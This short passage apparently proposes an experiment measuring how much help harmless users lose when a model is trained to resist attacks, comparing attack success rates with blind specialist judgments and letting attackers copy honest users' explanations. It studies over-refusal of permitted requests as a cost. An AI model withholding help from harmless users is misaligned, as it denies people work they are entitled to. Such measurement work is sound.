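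To find out how much help harmless users must lose for a model to resist attacks, researchers could train one model with several methods, each at many settings, and plot the attack success rate against the useful information that harmless users get. They would need long harmless conversations as well as attacks, and attackers who are free to copy the explanations that honest users give. Specialists would read the same conversations without knowing who wrote them and decide when to help. If the best models did as well as the specialists, the remaining loss would probably come from requests that no one can judge from the text. If the specialists could stop the same attacks while helping many more people, better training could still reduce the loss.
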